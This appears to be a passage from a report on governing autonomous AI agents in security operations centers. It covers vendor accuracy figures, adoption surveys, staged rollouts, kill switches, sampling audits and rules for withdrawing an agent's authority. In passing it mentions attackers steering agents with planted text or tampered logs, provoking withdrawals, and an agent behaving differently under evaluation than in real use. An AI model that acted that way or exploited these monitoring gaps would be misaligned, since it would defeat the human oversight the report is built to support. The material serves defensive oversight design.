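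The Cloud Security Alliance and the agencies disagree about whether a person must approve the most consequential containments. The Cloud Security Alliance gives autonomous security incident response as an example of work for a Principal agent, a level an agent could reach 14 weeks after installation. The agencies would require a person to approve each high-impact action. They leave it to each organization to classify its actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so a company has to decide whether isolating an office laptop is low-risk.

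### What vendors' figures measure

CrowdStrike announced in February 2025 that its triage agent, Charlotte AI, agreed with the company's analysts' decisions more than 98% of the time (CrowdStrike, 2025). The figure predates current models, but it shows how much a headline percentage can leave out. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases or report separate results for attacks and harmless alerts. The 98% also covers only triage decisions, not the agent's recommendations for handling each alert.

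The comparison wasn't independent either. The analysts work for CrowdStrike's managed security service, which helped develop the agent, and CrowdStrike trained the agent on millions of real triage decisions. The agent may therefore agree with the analysts partly because it learned their habits, including their mistakes.

CrowdStrike calculated in the announcement that the agent saves an average customer more than 40 hours a week, at five minutes per alert, which implies about 480 alerts. As a rough estimate, 98% agreement would mean that the agent and the analysts disagreed on about ten of those alerts each week. The agreement rate would be the same whether the agent had wrongly called all ten malicious or all ten harmless. CrowdStrike says customers can use the agent's output to contain systems automatically, and for such a customer the first error could isolate ten machines for no reason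 every week, while the second could leave ten attacks uncontained.

UnderDefense's *Deploying an AI SOC* (2026) reports that the company's system automatically closes more than 95% of items as false positives. That figure measures how much work the system removes, not how often it is right, since an agent that closed every alert without examining it would score 100%.

UnderDefense also runs each test case five to fifteen times before relying on a detection, because an agent may answer differently each time. This is sensible, but even 15 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% on that test case, and they provide no information about other attacks.

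*Human in the Loop SOC Design* (UnderDefense, 2026) recommends giving an agent more authority only on the basis of its measured false-positive performance, and only when a human administrator approves. An agent can reduce its false positives by flagging fewer alerts, so it could gain authority under this rule while missing more attacks.

Some researchers report false alarms and missed attacks separately. *SENTINEL-RL* had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 on labeled attacks from a public dataset covering 58 days of real network activity. About nine in every 100 of its detections were wrong, and it missed 13 in every 100 attacks. Its developers ran the test themselves, but other researchers can use the same data to check the results. The test did not measure what would have happened if the machines it flagged had been contained.

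### What adopters report

UnderDefense repeats a claim that about 70% of organizations require human approval for an AI's actions and only about 14% allow unsupervised remediation. It gives no source, but the figures probably come from a survey in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), which reports matching numbers. Darktrace, which sells AI security software, says it surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries with the research firm AimPoint Group in October and November 2025.

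Respondents chose the level of AI autonomy in their SOC:

| Respondents | Can act independently, including some remediation | Can act with human approval | Only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 70% | 13% |
| Chief information security officers (CISOs) | 18% | 75% | 5% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% |

These are shares of respondents, not organizations, and several respondents may work for the same company. The answer that 14% chose also refers to "some remediation actions", which could describe a company that lets AI quarantine suspicious emails but do nothing else.

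CISOs were twice as likely as threat analysts to report that their systems act independently, and Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how much autonomy those systems have. Crowley (2026) found a similar gap in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, where 59% of security leaders but only 32% of practitioners said that management pays close attention to the SOC's hiring and retention needs. A company that wants to know what its agent may do should check the agent's permissions instead of asking the CISO.

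A newer survey suggests that automatic action is more common among companies that already use AI. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports the results for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst. The research firm ViB surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners, about 100 of whom used AI in their SOC. Of those users, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and another 13% also allowed medium-risk actions. A further 44% let it recommend actions for a person to execute, 13% kept it to read-only triage, and none granted it full autonomy.

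The combined 43% is three times Darktrace's 14%, but companies didn't necessarily triple the authority they grant within a year. Prophet's figures appear to cover only AI users, and Prophet asked about low-risk actions separately.

In Prophet's survey, only 30% of these users said that the AI's verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, but 43% let it act automatically. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% let it act with a lower agreement rate or without measuring agreement. This could be reasonable for blocking an address that nobody in the company uses, but it would be much harder to justify for disabling accounts.

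The users could name several ways in which they check verdicts:

| Method | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| A person reviews every verdict before closure | 57% |
| Senior analysts check a sample | 40% |
| Tests against labeled data or red-team exercises | 32% |
| The vendor's accuracy figures | 19% |
| No formal process | 5% |

Fewer than a third of organizations run tests with known answers, the most direct way to find attacks that both the AI and the analysts would miss.

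Many SOCs may not keep the records that a promotion gate needs. In Crowley's survey report, which the security vendor Horizon3.ai distributes, 79% of the 444 respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it a defined part of their operations. More than half of the users therefore had no agreed process, and Crowley warns that most of them lack consistent validation. An analyst who pastes alerts into a chatbot may find it helpful without producing evidence of how often it is wrong.

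Confidence in AI also exceeds its use. Torq, which sells security automation, based *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026) on a Sapio Research survey of more than 450 CISOs and SOC leaders. Torq's *Mastering SOC Automation in 2026* (2026) reports that 97% of leaders believed AI could handle triage but only 35% used it for that. CyberSensus' *AI in the SOC Is Everywhere and Delivering Almost Nothing* describes a survey of about 200 SOCs by SOC-CMM, which publishes a method for assessing them, in which only 29% said that AI had delivered good or excellent value. Neither survey measures reliability, since a SOC can find an agent useful even if it makes mistakes, and an accurate agent may save little time.

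Accounts from individual companies provide more detail but usually don't cover containment. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a Help Net Security column from the vendor Exaforce, describes Exaforce's customer Invisible Technologies. Exaforce's agent once traced suspicious activity on a cloud account to a shared employee workspace, and the team could quickly confirm it was harmless. Invisible cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the equivalent of more than six full-time employees. The column argues that companies are letting AI act, but its example covers only triage and gives no error rate.

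Sophos both sells and uses such systems. Its regional CISO, Aaron Bugal, told PCQuest that autonomous functions close more than half of the cases in its managed service. He recommends watching the agent's decisions especially closely during the first 90 to 180 days. An agent on the Cloud Security Alliance's fastest schedule would reach the highest level after 98 days, near the low end of that range. Bugal also describes taking reversible precautions before an investigation ends, such as preventing a user from opening new sessions.

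### Evidence other than error rates

Organizations also accept evidence largely unrelated to an agent's accuracy. Torq's *AI SOC Report Digital Infographic 2026* (2026) lists what would build leaders' confidence in AI: full transparency into its decisions (46%), strong privacy protections (41%), compliance certifications (32%) and human controls (29%). Rapid7's *AI in the SOC Omdia Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 500 security professionals, reports that buyers want transparency, human expertise and accountability.

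A tested undo procedure makes mistakes cheaper, so it can justify accepting more of them. In the earlier example, wrongly isolating a laptop cost \$500, and isolation made sense if the chance of an attack was above 4.8%. If releasing the laptop quickly cuts that cost to \$50, the threshold falls to 0.5%. But the release has to work in practice, and it can't help with an attack the agent missed.

Whether an action is reversible depends on which of its effects a company counts. UnderDefense classifies isolating a computer and disabling an account as irreversible, and requires approval for both. Software can reverse either action, but it can't recover an employee's lost afternoon of work or restart a failed payroll run.

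Audit logs help people find mistakes if someone reads them. For every decision, *SENTINEL-RL* records the network's state, the action, the time and the version of the decision-making software, so a reviewer can reconstruct the decision and separate one version's results from another's. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise against letting agents write to their own logs, because an attacker who hijacks an agent could use that access to hide the evidence.

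A named owner has a reason to examine the evidence before a promotion and the authority to refuse it. The agencies recommend defining legal accountability in advance, because an error can be hard to trace when several agents contribute to one decision. Naming an owner doesn't make the agent more accurate, and it adds no protection if the owner signs off without checking the evidence.

An agent's explanations are the most ambiguous of these grounds for widening its authority. An explanation can expose a mistake, for instance by citing evidence from the wrong machine, but it can also make a mistake more convincing, as may have happened with the planted "not malicious" verdicts in Bono's phishing trial. In Darktrace's survey, 89% of respondents said they had good visibility into their AI's reasoning, yet 74% were limiting its autonomy until explanations improved. A company can test explanations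 by planting wrong ones and counting how many its analysts catch.

### How fast to widen authority

People who favor quickly widening an agent's authority point out that SOCs already leave many alerts unexamined. Prophet's respondents reported that an average of 28% of their alerts go uninvestigated, and 60% said at least one such alert had later turned out to matter. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* cites a Dropzone AI survey that found 55% go uninvestigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a similar result from a study that another vendor, Crogl, commissioned. Fuchs writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) that many organizations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. The estimates differ widely, and most come from companies that sell a solution, but all describe a large backlog.

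The alert backlog is a good argument for letting agents investigate, but investigating doesn't require permission to contain threats. Dropzone's own agent has read-only access, and Brett Candon, a vice president at the company, says it only collects evidence and can't take any action in a customer's systems. If it finds a real attack among the neglected alerts, a person can still decide what to do.

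Attack speed is a better argument for letting the agent contain threats without approval. Prophet's respondents took a median of 23 minutes to pick up an alert. In the earlier example, an average attacker moved to another system 14 minutes after the agent asked for approval. If approval requests waited as long as ordinary alerts, more than half would still be unanswered by then. A SOC might answer urgent requests much faster, so it should measure its own response times before using this argument.

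Human approval can also be too fast to provide much protection. *SENTINEL-RL* reports a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to human approval. Approving that quickly requires someone already waiting at the screen and leaves them almost no time to question the recommendation. People who favor wider authority can reasonably ask how many mistakes such an approval would prevent.

The case for keeping approval rests on rare but severe errors. UnderDefense points out that an agent with 99% accuracy still gets one action in a hundred wrong, which means many errors a day if it acts thousands of times. Dan Petrillo of the security company BlueVoyant, whose views appear in Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, adds that agents struggle when their data fails, such as when an update to another company's firewall breaks the software that reads its logs. An experienced analyst may notice the missing data, but an agent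 might take it to mean that nothing is wrong, much as the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test did with empty search results.

The amount of evidence needed to rule out a severe error depends on what the agent can do. Suppose that acting immediately saves \$200 per action compared with waiting for approval, but that the agent occasionally isolates a critical server, which costs \$400,000 each time. If an approver would have caught every such mistake, acting immediately saves money overall only if the mistakes happen less than once in 2,000 actions. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 actions without a mistake of this kind, or two and a half years at 200 actions a month.

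Suppose the agent's credentials prevent it from touching servers, and its worst mistake would interrupt one employee's work, at a cost of \$4,000. Acting immediately is then worthwhile as long as fewer than one action in 20 goes wrong, and 59 cases without a mistake are enough to show that. The company can therefore widen the agent's authority over laptops within weeks while still requiring approval for servers, even if the agent has never made a mistake on either.

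If a company plants wrong recommendations for one class of action and its approvers accept most of them, approval is delaying those actions without preventing many mistakes. That should persuade supporters of approval to relax it for that class. A randomized trial would be more convincing. For laptop isolations that meet all the conditions, the software could act immediately in a random half of cases and ask for approval in the rest. The company would then compare how far attacks spread and how much work employees lost in each group. At ten real attacks a month, each group would include about 60 after a year, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. The company would learn very little about rare disasters.

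Supporters of widening the agent's authority faster should reconsider if approvers catch most planted mistakes and usually answer before attackers move on. They should also reconsider if testers can trick the agent into isolating machines that aren't under attack, because an attacker could do the same even if the agent has a good record.

A hospital might require a doctor or manager to approve disconnecting a ward's computers even if an agent would make fewer mistakes, because an error rate doesn't determine who should be accountable for a mistake. The hospital could still change its position if, for example, a named executive accepted responsibility in writing for that class of action, and staff showed in a rehearsal that they could reconnect the ward quickly enough to prevent harm to patients.

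## Checking, narrowing and withdrawing authority after it is granted

Once an agent passes its promotion gate, the company can let it start acting in stages. A careful rollout begins with one action class on a small group of machines and changes as little as possible at each step, so that the company can tell what caused any change in the results.

### Widening authority in steps

Suppose a company has 5,000 laptops and its agent proposes about 200 isolations a month. The company could put the laptop entry into use like this:

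| Step | Laptops | Rate limit | Review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | One an hour | Every isolation, the same day | Three months, about 60 isolations |
| 2 | The same 500 | One an hour | A random half, plus every complaint | One month, about 20 isolations |
| 3 | 2,000 | Three an hour | A random half, plus every complaint | Two months, about 160 isolations |
| 4 | All 5,000 | Five an hour | A random half, plus every complaint | As long as the agent has the authority |

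The company should pick the 500 laptops at random from every department. If it asked for volunteers from IT, it would learn little about how isolation affects a payroll clerk.

After sixty isolations without a mistake, the company can infer only that at most 5% are wrongful, so it still relies on its earlier trials to support a stricter limit. The first step mainly tests what shadow mode couldn't. For each isolation, a reviewer checks that the evidence met the entry's conditions and that the agent named the right laptop. The reviewer then records the same outcomes as after an approved isolation, such as whether the release worked. The second step changes only the amount of review, which shows whether the sample and the complaints still reveal problems.

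*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists further ways to limit a trial on live systems, such as capping the number of tool calls or the running time. It also requires a stated stop condition and a person with explicit authority to stop the trial.

Stopping an agent should be easier than promoting it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, but lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval. In a SOC, the people who can stop the agent could include help desk staff, who hear first from employees who have lost their connection. Restarting the agent should require approval from the entry's owner.

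The Cloud Security Alliance's framework specifies a manual kill switch that works in under a second. Woodruff (2026), in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, recommends testing such switches every quarter. He founded MassiveScale.AI, which sells training in the framework, but the advice is sound because an untested switch may not work. The switch should revoke the agent's credentials instead of instructing the agent to stop. It should also leave isolated laptops isolated, since some may be infected. In *SENTINEL-RL*, the incident ticket includes a reversal script for each proposed action, so an analyst can undo actions one at a time.

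### How acting removes the comparison

During the shadow trial, an analyst decided every case independently. Once the agent closes an alert itself, the company has no analyst's decision to compare with the agent's.

In the selective labels problem, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares it to verification bias in medicine, which distorts a test's measured accuracy when only selected patients receive the definitive examination. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most. In a SOC, analysts who see only the alerts the agent escalates can find its false alarms but not the attacks it dismissed.

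An agent that learns from past cases can make this worse. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a system that suppresses whatever it scores as unimportant, so it never observes the result or corrects the score. The paper proposes auditing suppressed cases at a known rate that doesn't depend on the score.

With a random holdout, a company can keep a small shadow trial running indefinitely after it gives the agent authority to act on alerts. Software picks, say, 5% of alerts at random. The agent logs its decision on those but takes no action, and an analyst decides without seeing the log.

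Holdouts suit closures better than containments. If the company held out 5% of its 200 isolations a month, analysts would have to handle ten of them, and any real attack among the ten could spread before an analyst acted. If eight were real attacks and each cost \$10,000, as in the earlier example, the holdout would cost \$80,000 a month. Reviewing isolations afterwards avoids this delay.

Analysts can also review a random sample of closed alerts afterwards. Suppose 0.5% of the alerts that an agent closes hide attacks, and analysts review 100 a month. The chance that they find at least one is

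$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

In the other 61% of months, the review finds nothing and the agent looks perfect, even though about 50 attacks are getting through if it closes 10,000 alerts a month. Analysts would have to review about 600 alerts a month to have a 95% chance of finding one. A holdout of 100 alerts has the same limitation because it also has to include a missed attack by chance.

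The 39% chance of finding an attack also assumes that reviewers recognize every attack they see. At the miss rates in Bono's phishing trial, that chance falls to 34% for unaided reviewers and 24% for those who see the agent's benign verdict, so reviewers should not see the verdict.

The company can find more misses with the same effort by concentrating its reviews on doubtful cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people review every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share $\gamma$ of the rest. An error found in the random sample raises the threshold sharply, because it represents about $1/\gamma$ errors above the threshold. An error below the threshold, which people would have caught in any case, lowers it slightly.

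For example, an agent closes 10,000 alerts. Analysts review 690 of them, made up of the 500 least certain and 2% of the other 9,500. They find 12 attacks in the first group and one in the second. Because the second group is a 2% sample, that one attack represents about 50, so the agent probably missed about 62 attacks, of which analysts caught 13.

The method aims to keep the share of errors that nobody reviews near a target $\alpha$. If $\text{Err}(T)$ is that share after $T$ decisions, $n_T$ is the expected number of errors and $\eta$ sets how far the threshold moves each time, then

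$$|\text{Err}(T) - \alpha| \le \frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n_T}$$

This guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the cases, unlike most guarantees of this kind. But it is weak when errors are rare, as Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge. With 2% spot checks, $1/\gamma$ is 50, so the agent has to make at least 1,000 errors before the bound comes within five percentage points of the target. At 60 errors a year, that takes more than 16 years. The guarantee also assumes that reviewers never overlook an error. The researchers tested the method on harmful requests to language models and on data labeling, not on security alerts.

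### What complaints and later incidents add

Employees who lose their connection usually call the help desk, so complaints can reveal wrongful isolations that the sample missed. But someone on holiday won't notice, and someone whose laptop reconnects after four hours may blame the network. To estimate how many people complain, the company could isolate the laptops of 20 employees who have agreed to the test but don't know its date. If 14 call, complaints reveal roughly 70% of isolations that interrupt someone's work.

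Complaints reveal almost no missed attacks, because people can't report an intruder they haven't noticed. The company finds out about missed attacks mainly when a later investigation finds a compromised machine. Someone should then search the log for every related alert the agent closed. This search confirms misses that sampling might not catch, but only after a delay. At the median of 14 days that Mandiant reported, about half of the intrusions that begin today will still be undetected in two weeks, so the company should keep updating each month's count of misses for several months.

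Isolating a laptop early may also look like a mistake when judged by its outcome, even if it stopped a real attack. Reviewers should examine the laptop before they count an error, and they should have an "unclear" category for cases they can't settle.

### When to withdraw authority

Before the rollout, the company should write a withdrawal rule that states how many errors lead to what response. Once people depend on the agent, they may find a reason to excuse each mistake.

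Suppose the company granted authority on the assumption that at most 1% of isolations are wrongful, and reviewers examine 100 a month. The table shows how often three possible rules would withdraw authority in a given month, depending on the agent's true error rate:

| Wrongful isolations that trigger withdrawal | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more in 100 | 8% | 32% | 88% |
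| Four or more in 100 | 2% | 14% | 74% |
| Five or more in 100 | 0.3% | 5% | 56% |

A threshold of four errors is a reasonable compromise. An agent whose error rate has risen to 5% has less than a 2% chance of going three months without reaching it, and reviewers can act as soon as they find the fourth error. However, an agent whose error rate has risen only to 2% will take longer to reach the threshold.

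False alarms also accumulate. Over 12 monthly checks, an agent whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 20% chance of losing its authority at least once, compared with about 2% for an agent at 0.5%. Because a withdrawal doesn't prove that the agent has failed, the company should return it to recommend-only mode while someone investigates.

This approach works poorly for rare actions. At two account lockouts a week, collecting 100 cases takes almost a year. A rule of two errors in 20 cases takes ten weeks and has about the same false alarm rate, but it catches a 5% error rate only 26% of the time. For such actions, the company has to depend on immediate triggers and the cap on how many the agent may take.

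Missed attacks need a separate rule. When the agent misses too many, the company should withdraw its authority to close alerts, because withdrawing its authority to isolate laptops would only leave more attacks uncontained. If the company runs 20 test attacks a quarter and withdraws the authority when the agent misses two or more, an agent that misses one attack in 60 would trigger the rule in about 4% of quarters, while an agent that misses 15% of attacks would trigger it in 82%.

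Some single errors should end the agent's authority immediately:

- It acts on an excluded asset or goes past its rate limit.
- A release command fails and an employee stays disconnected.
- Text written by an attacker influences an action.
- Someone finds that the agent, or an intruder using its access, has altered the log.

Several of these show that a safeguard has failed, so the agent's record is no longer reassuring. Others do too much harm to wait for four of them. Suppose the company assumed that the agent would wrongly isolate a critical server less than once in 2,000 actions, but the agent does so within its first 200. The assumption could still be right, but an agent with an error rate of one in 2,000 would make this error that early only about 10% of the time. *HAIF* likewise demotes an agent immediately after a critical error, and otherwise after two consecutive cycles above the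 permitted error rate. The Cloud Security Alliance automatically demotes an agent at its highest level after any significant incident.

In an individual draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF, Sato proposes that an agent's record should be used only to make recommendations, and that people should decide whether to raise or reduce its authority. This makes sense for raising authority, but if an agent makes an error at 3 a.m., hours may pass before someone decides to reduce it. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) requires authorization to raise an agent's autonomy but not to reduce it.

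Attackers can exploit automatic withdrawal. Shajari warns of "authority-denial attacks", in which an adversary produces bad evidence about an agent so that it loses its permissions. An intruder could provoke four wrongful isolations on Friday afternoon and begin the real attack once the agent has to ask for approval. An automatic withdrawal should therefore alert the on-call analyst, who can watch for an attack and answer the agent's approval requests.

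### Narrowing without stopping

If all four wrongful isolations involved developers' laptops, the company can exclude developers' laptops from the entry and leave the rest unchanged. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes revoking a tool, which takes away what the agent can reach, from "fencing", which restricts how it may use a tool it keeps. Revocation would take away the isolation command, while a fence might limit each isolation to one hour. The narrower entry needs to be tested on new cases, as does a list written after the trial.

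When a company reduces an agent's authority, it also has to deal with actions already in progress. An isolation order that the agent sent to an offline laptop on Friday could take effect on Monday, even if the company withdrew the agent's authority on Saturday. AWS describes a design in which enforcement software checks the agent's current authority at every call, typically within milliseconds. This immediately blocks new calls that the agent is no longer allowed to make, but someone still has to cancel orders already sent.

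### Changes that make earlier evidence out of date

An agent's authority can lose its justification even if the agent makes no mistakes, because the system may have changed since the evidence for granting that authority was collected.

| What changed | What the earlier evidence no longer covers | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | Verdicts and choice of action | Replay, seeded attacks and a shadow trial |
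| Tools | Whether the agent reads data correctly and its commands work | Replay and tests on spare machines |
| Detection rules | The mix of alerts, and whether two detections are independent | A shadow trial on the affected alerts |
| Network | Exclusions, undo procedures and the cost of a mistake | Release tests and a review of the entry |

The agent's memory also belongs in the first row. Changes to the network are easy to overlook because the agent itself hasn't changed. For example, if a company moves its staff to a full-tunnel VPN, a release command that worked in every test may stop reaching the laptops.

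A new model can come out before an agent completes some promotion schedules. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. The three minimum periods in the Agentic Trust Framework add up to 98 days. An agent that started on the day Opus 5 came out could have begun acting on its own after 42 days, and would have had only 18 days at that level when Opus 5.5 came out. If releases continued at that pace, a company that switched to each new model and restarted the schedule would never reach the highest level.

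Pinning means staying on a fixed version of the model. The earlier evidence still applies to the agent, and the company can choose when to switch, unless the vendor withdraws the version first. But the agent remains exposed to weaknesses that attackers have since discovered, and pinning does not address changes in the network or the detection rules.

Repeating part of the trial is quicker than starting again. The company replays the old cases, reruns the seeded attacks and spends a few weeks in shadow mode. Tests of the release command remain valid if the tools haven't changed. The repeated tests may miss the new model's mistakes because they were designed around the old model's.

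The best way to compare the old and new versions of the agent is to run them side by side. The old version keeps its authority while the new one decides the same alerts in shadow mode. Reviewers need to judge only the alerts on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 60 of 10,000 alerts and the new version is right in 40, it made 20 fewer mistakes, regardless of how many mistakes they share. The reviewers should still read the 20 cases the new version got wrong, because one might be a severe error that the old version never made. They should also plant test attacks, since the comparison can't reveal shared mistakes. The company pays for two agents during the comparison, and the old version's actions still determine what the new one sees.

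*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* sets out a similar path for updates that an agent proposes for itself. People freeze the candidate update, audit it, give it a limited share of live work and only then make it permanent. If it fails in live use, the previous version is restored. The candidate must stay unchanged during the trial. If a change is unavoidable, each new version normally counts as a new candidate.

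A company might combine these methods by pinning the agent version that has authority to act, running its successor in shadow mode, and then starting the successor at the first step of the rollout.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

Shajari's proposal of November 2026, assurance-conditioned continuous authorization (ACCA), would have software adjust permissions whenever the evidence behind them changes. A person first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Below it, each piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

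$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \land \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ describes the agent and its surroundings. The distinction is useful because a test result can remain genuine and up to date yet no longer apply. For example, 300 correct isolations with one model are still a valid record after the company installs another, but they don't describe the new agent.

ACCA recalculates authority in steps. A change in $X_t$ can mean that evidence no longer applies, which can leave a claim such as "the agent isolates laptops reliably" unsupported. The company's policy then determines what the agent may still do. Each change in authority gets a new version number, and the software rejects any action authorized under an old one. In a SOC, this could stop an isolation order authorized on Friday from taking effect on Monday if the agent's authority has changed since, provided that the last system to handle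 the order checks the number.

Shajari tested the idea with a simulated stock-trading agent. When the market moved outside the conditions of the earlier tests, the agent's limit fell from \$10,000 to \$1,000 per order and it could only propose orders. It regained its authority when the market returned to those conditions. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with a limit of \$5,000. An irrelevant change to the dashboard's color theme did not affect the agent's authority. An order authorized before a reduction never reached the simulated broker.

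These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not whether those rules lead to good decisions. Shajari states that the same project produced the framework, the software and the scenarios, and that 20 synthetic security-operations tests are not evidence that the method works in that field. The experiments showed authority shrinking and recovering, but not growing gradually as evidence accumulates. They did not compare ACCA with well-built existing systems that also reconsider permissions continuously.

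ACCA's most serious limitation for a SOC is that it responds only to changes it observes and that someone has linked to the evidence in advance. In SecODD's migration example, nobody had recorded the migration, so ACCA would probably have left the agent's authority in place too. Shajari also notes that an agent might behave differently during an evaluation than in real use, which would make valid and applicable evidence misleading. ACCA therefore helps the company act quickly and consistently on known changes, but the company still needs holdouts and reviews to find unknown ones.

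### Keeping people able to take the work back

Withdrawing authority returns work to the analysts, who may no longer have the time or skill to do it. If an agent has been closing 9,500 alerts a month and each takes an analyst 15 minutes, the company needs about 2,400 hours of analyst work a month to replace it, or 15 full-time people. A company that reduced its team after the rollout can't withdraw this authority all at once. It could instead withdraw authority only for the types of alert where the agent failed, and decide in advance which other types to leave unexamined.

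Analysts' skill is harder to measure than their time. Analysts who once saw hundreds of ordinary alerts a month may see only the few that the agent escalates, and new staff may never learn what normal activity looks like. *Making Agents More Consistent* describes moving people from catching errors to authorizing changes as a bet that can fail, and cites research on complacent operators as support.

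Complacency and loss of skill need different remedies. A complacent analyst could recognize the agent's mistake but doesn't look closely, whereas an analyst who has lost skill misses it even when looking closely. To tell them apart, a company can give analysts seeded attacks to investigate without the agent, and agent proposals with planted errors to approve or reject. If they find the attacks but approve the flawed proposals, the company should change how it presents approvals, because more practice at investigating won't help much. If they miss both, they probably need practice.

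The company should run the first of these tests before the rollout to have a baseline for later results. If ten analysts each investigate 20 seeded attacks, a fall in their combined recall from 80% to 60% would be hard to explain by chance, although the same fall for a single analyst could easily be bad luck.

The random holdout also gives analysts regular practice. With 5% of 10,000 monthly alerts held out, they investigate 500 without the agent's help, which takes about 125 hours. Most of these alerts will be harmless, so the company should add seeded attacks and occasionally have a shift work without the agent. It can also use such a shift to measure how many alerts the team can handle if someone has to switch the agent off.
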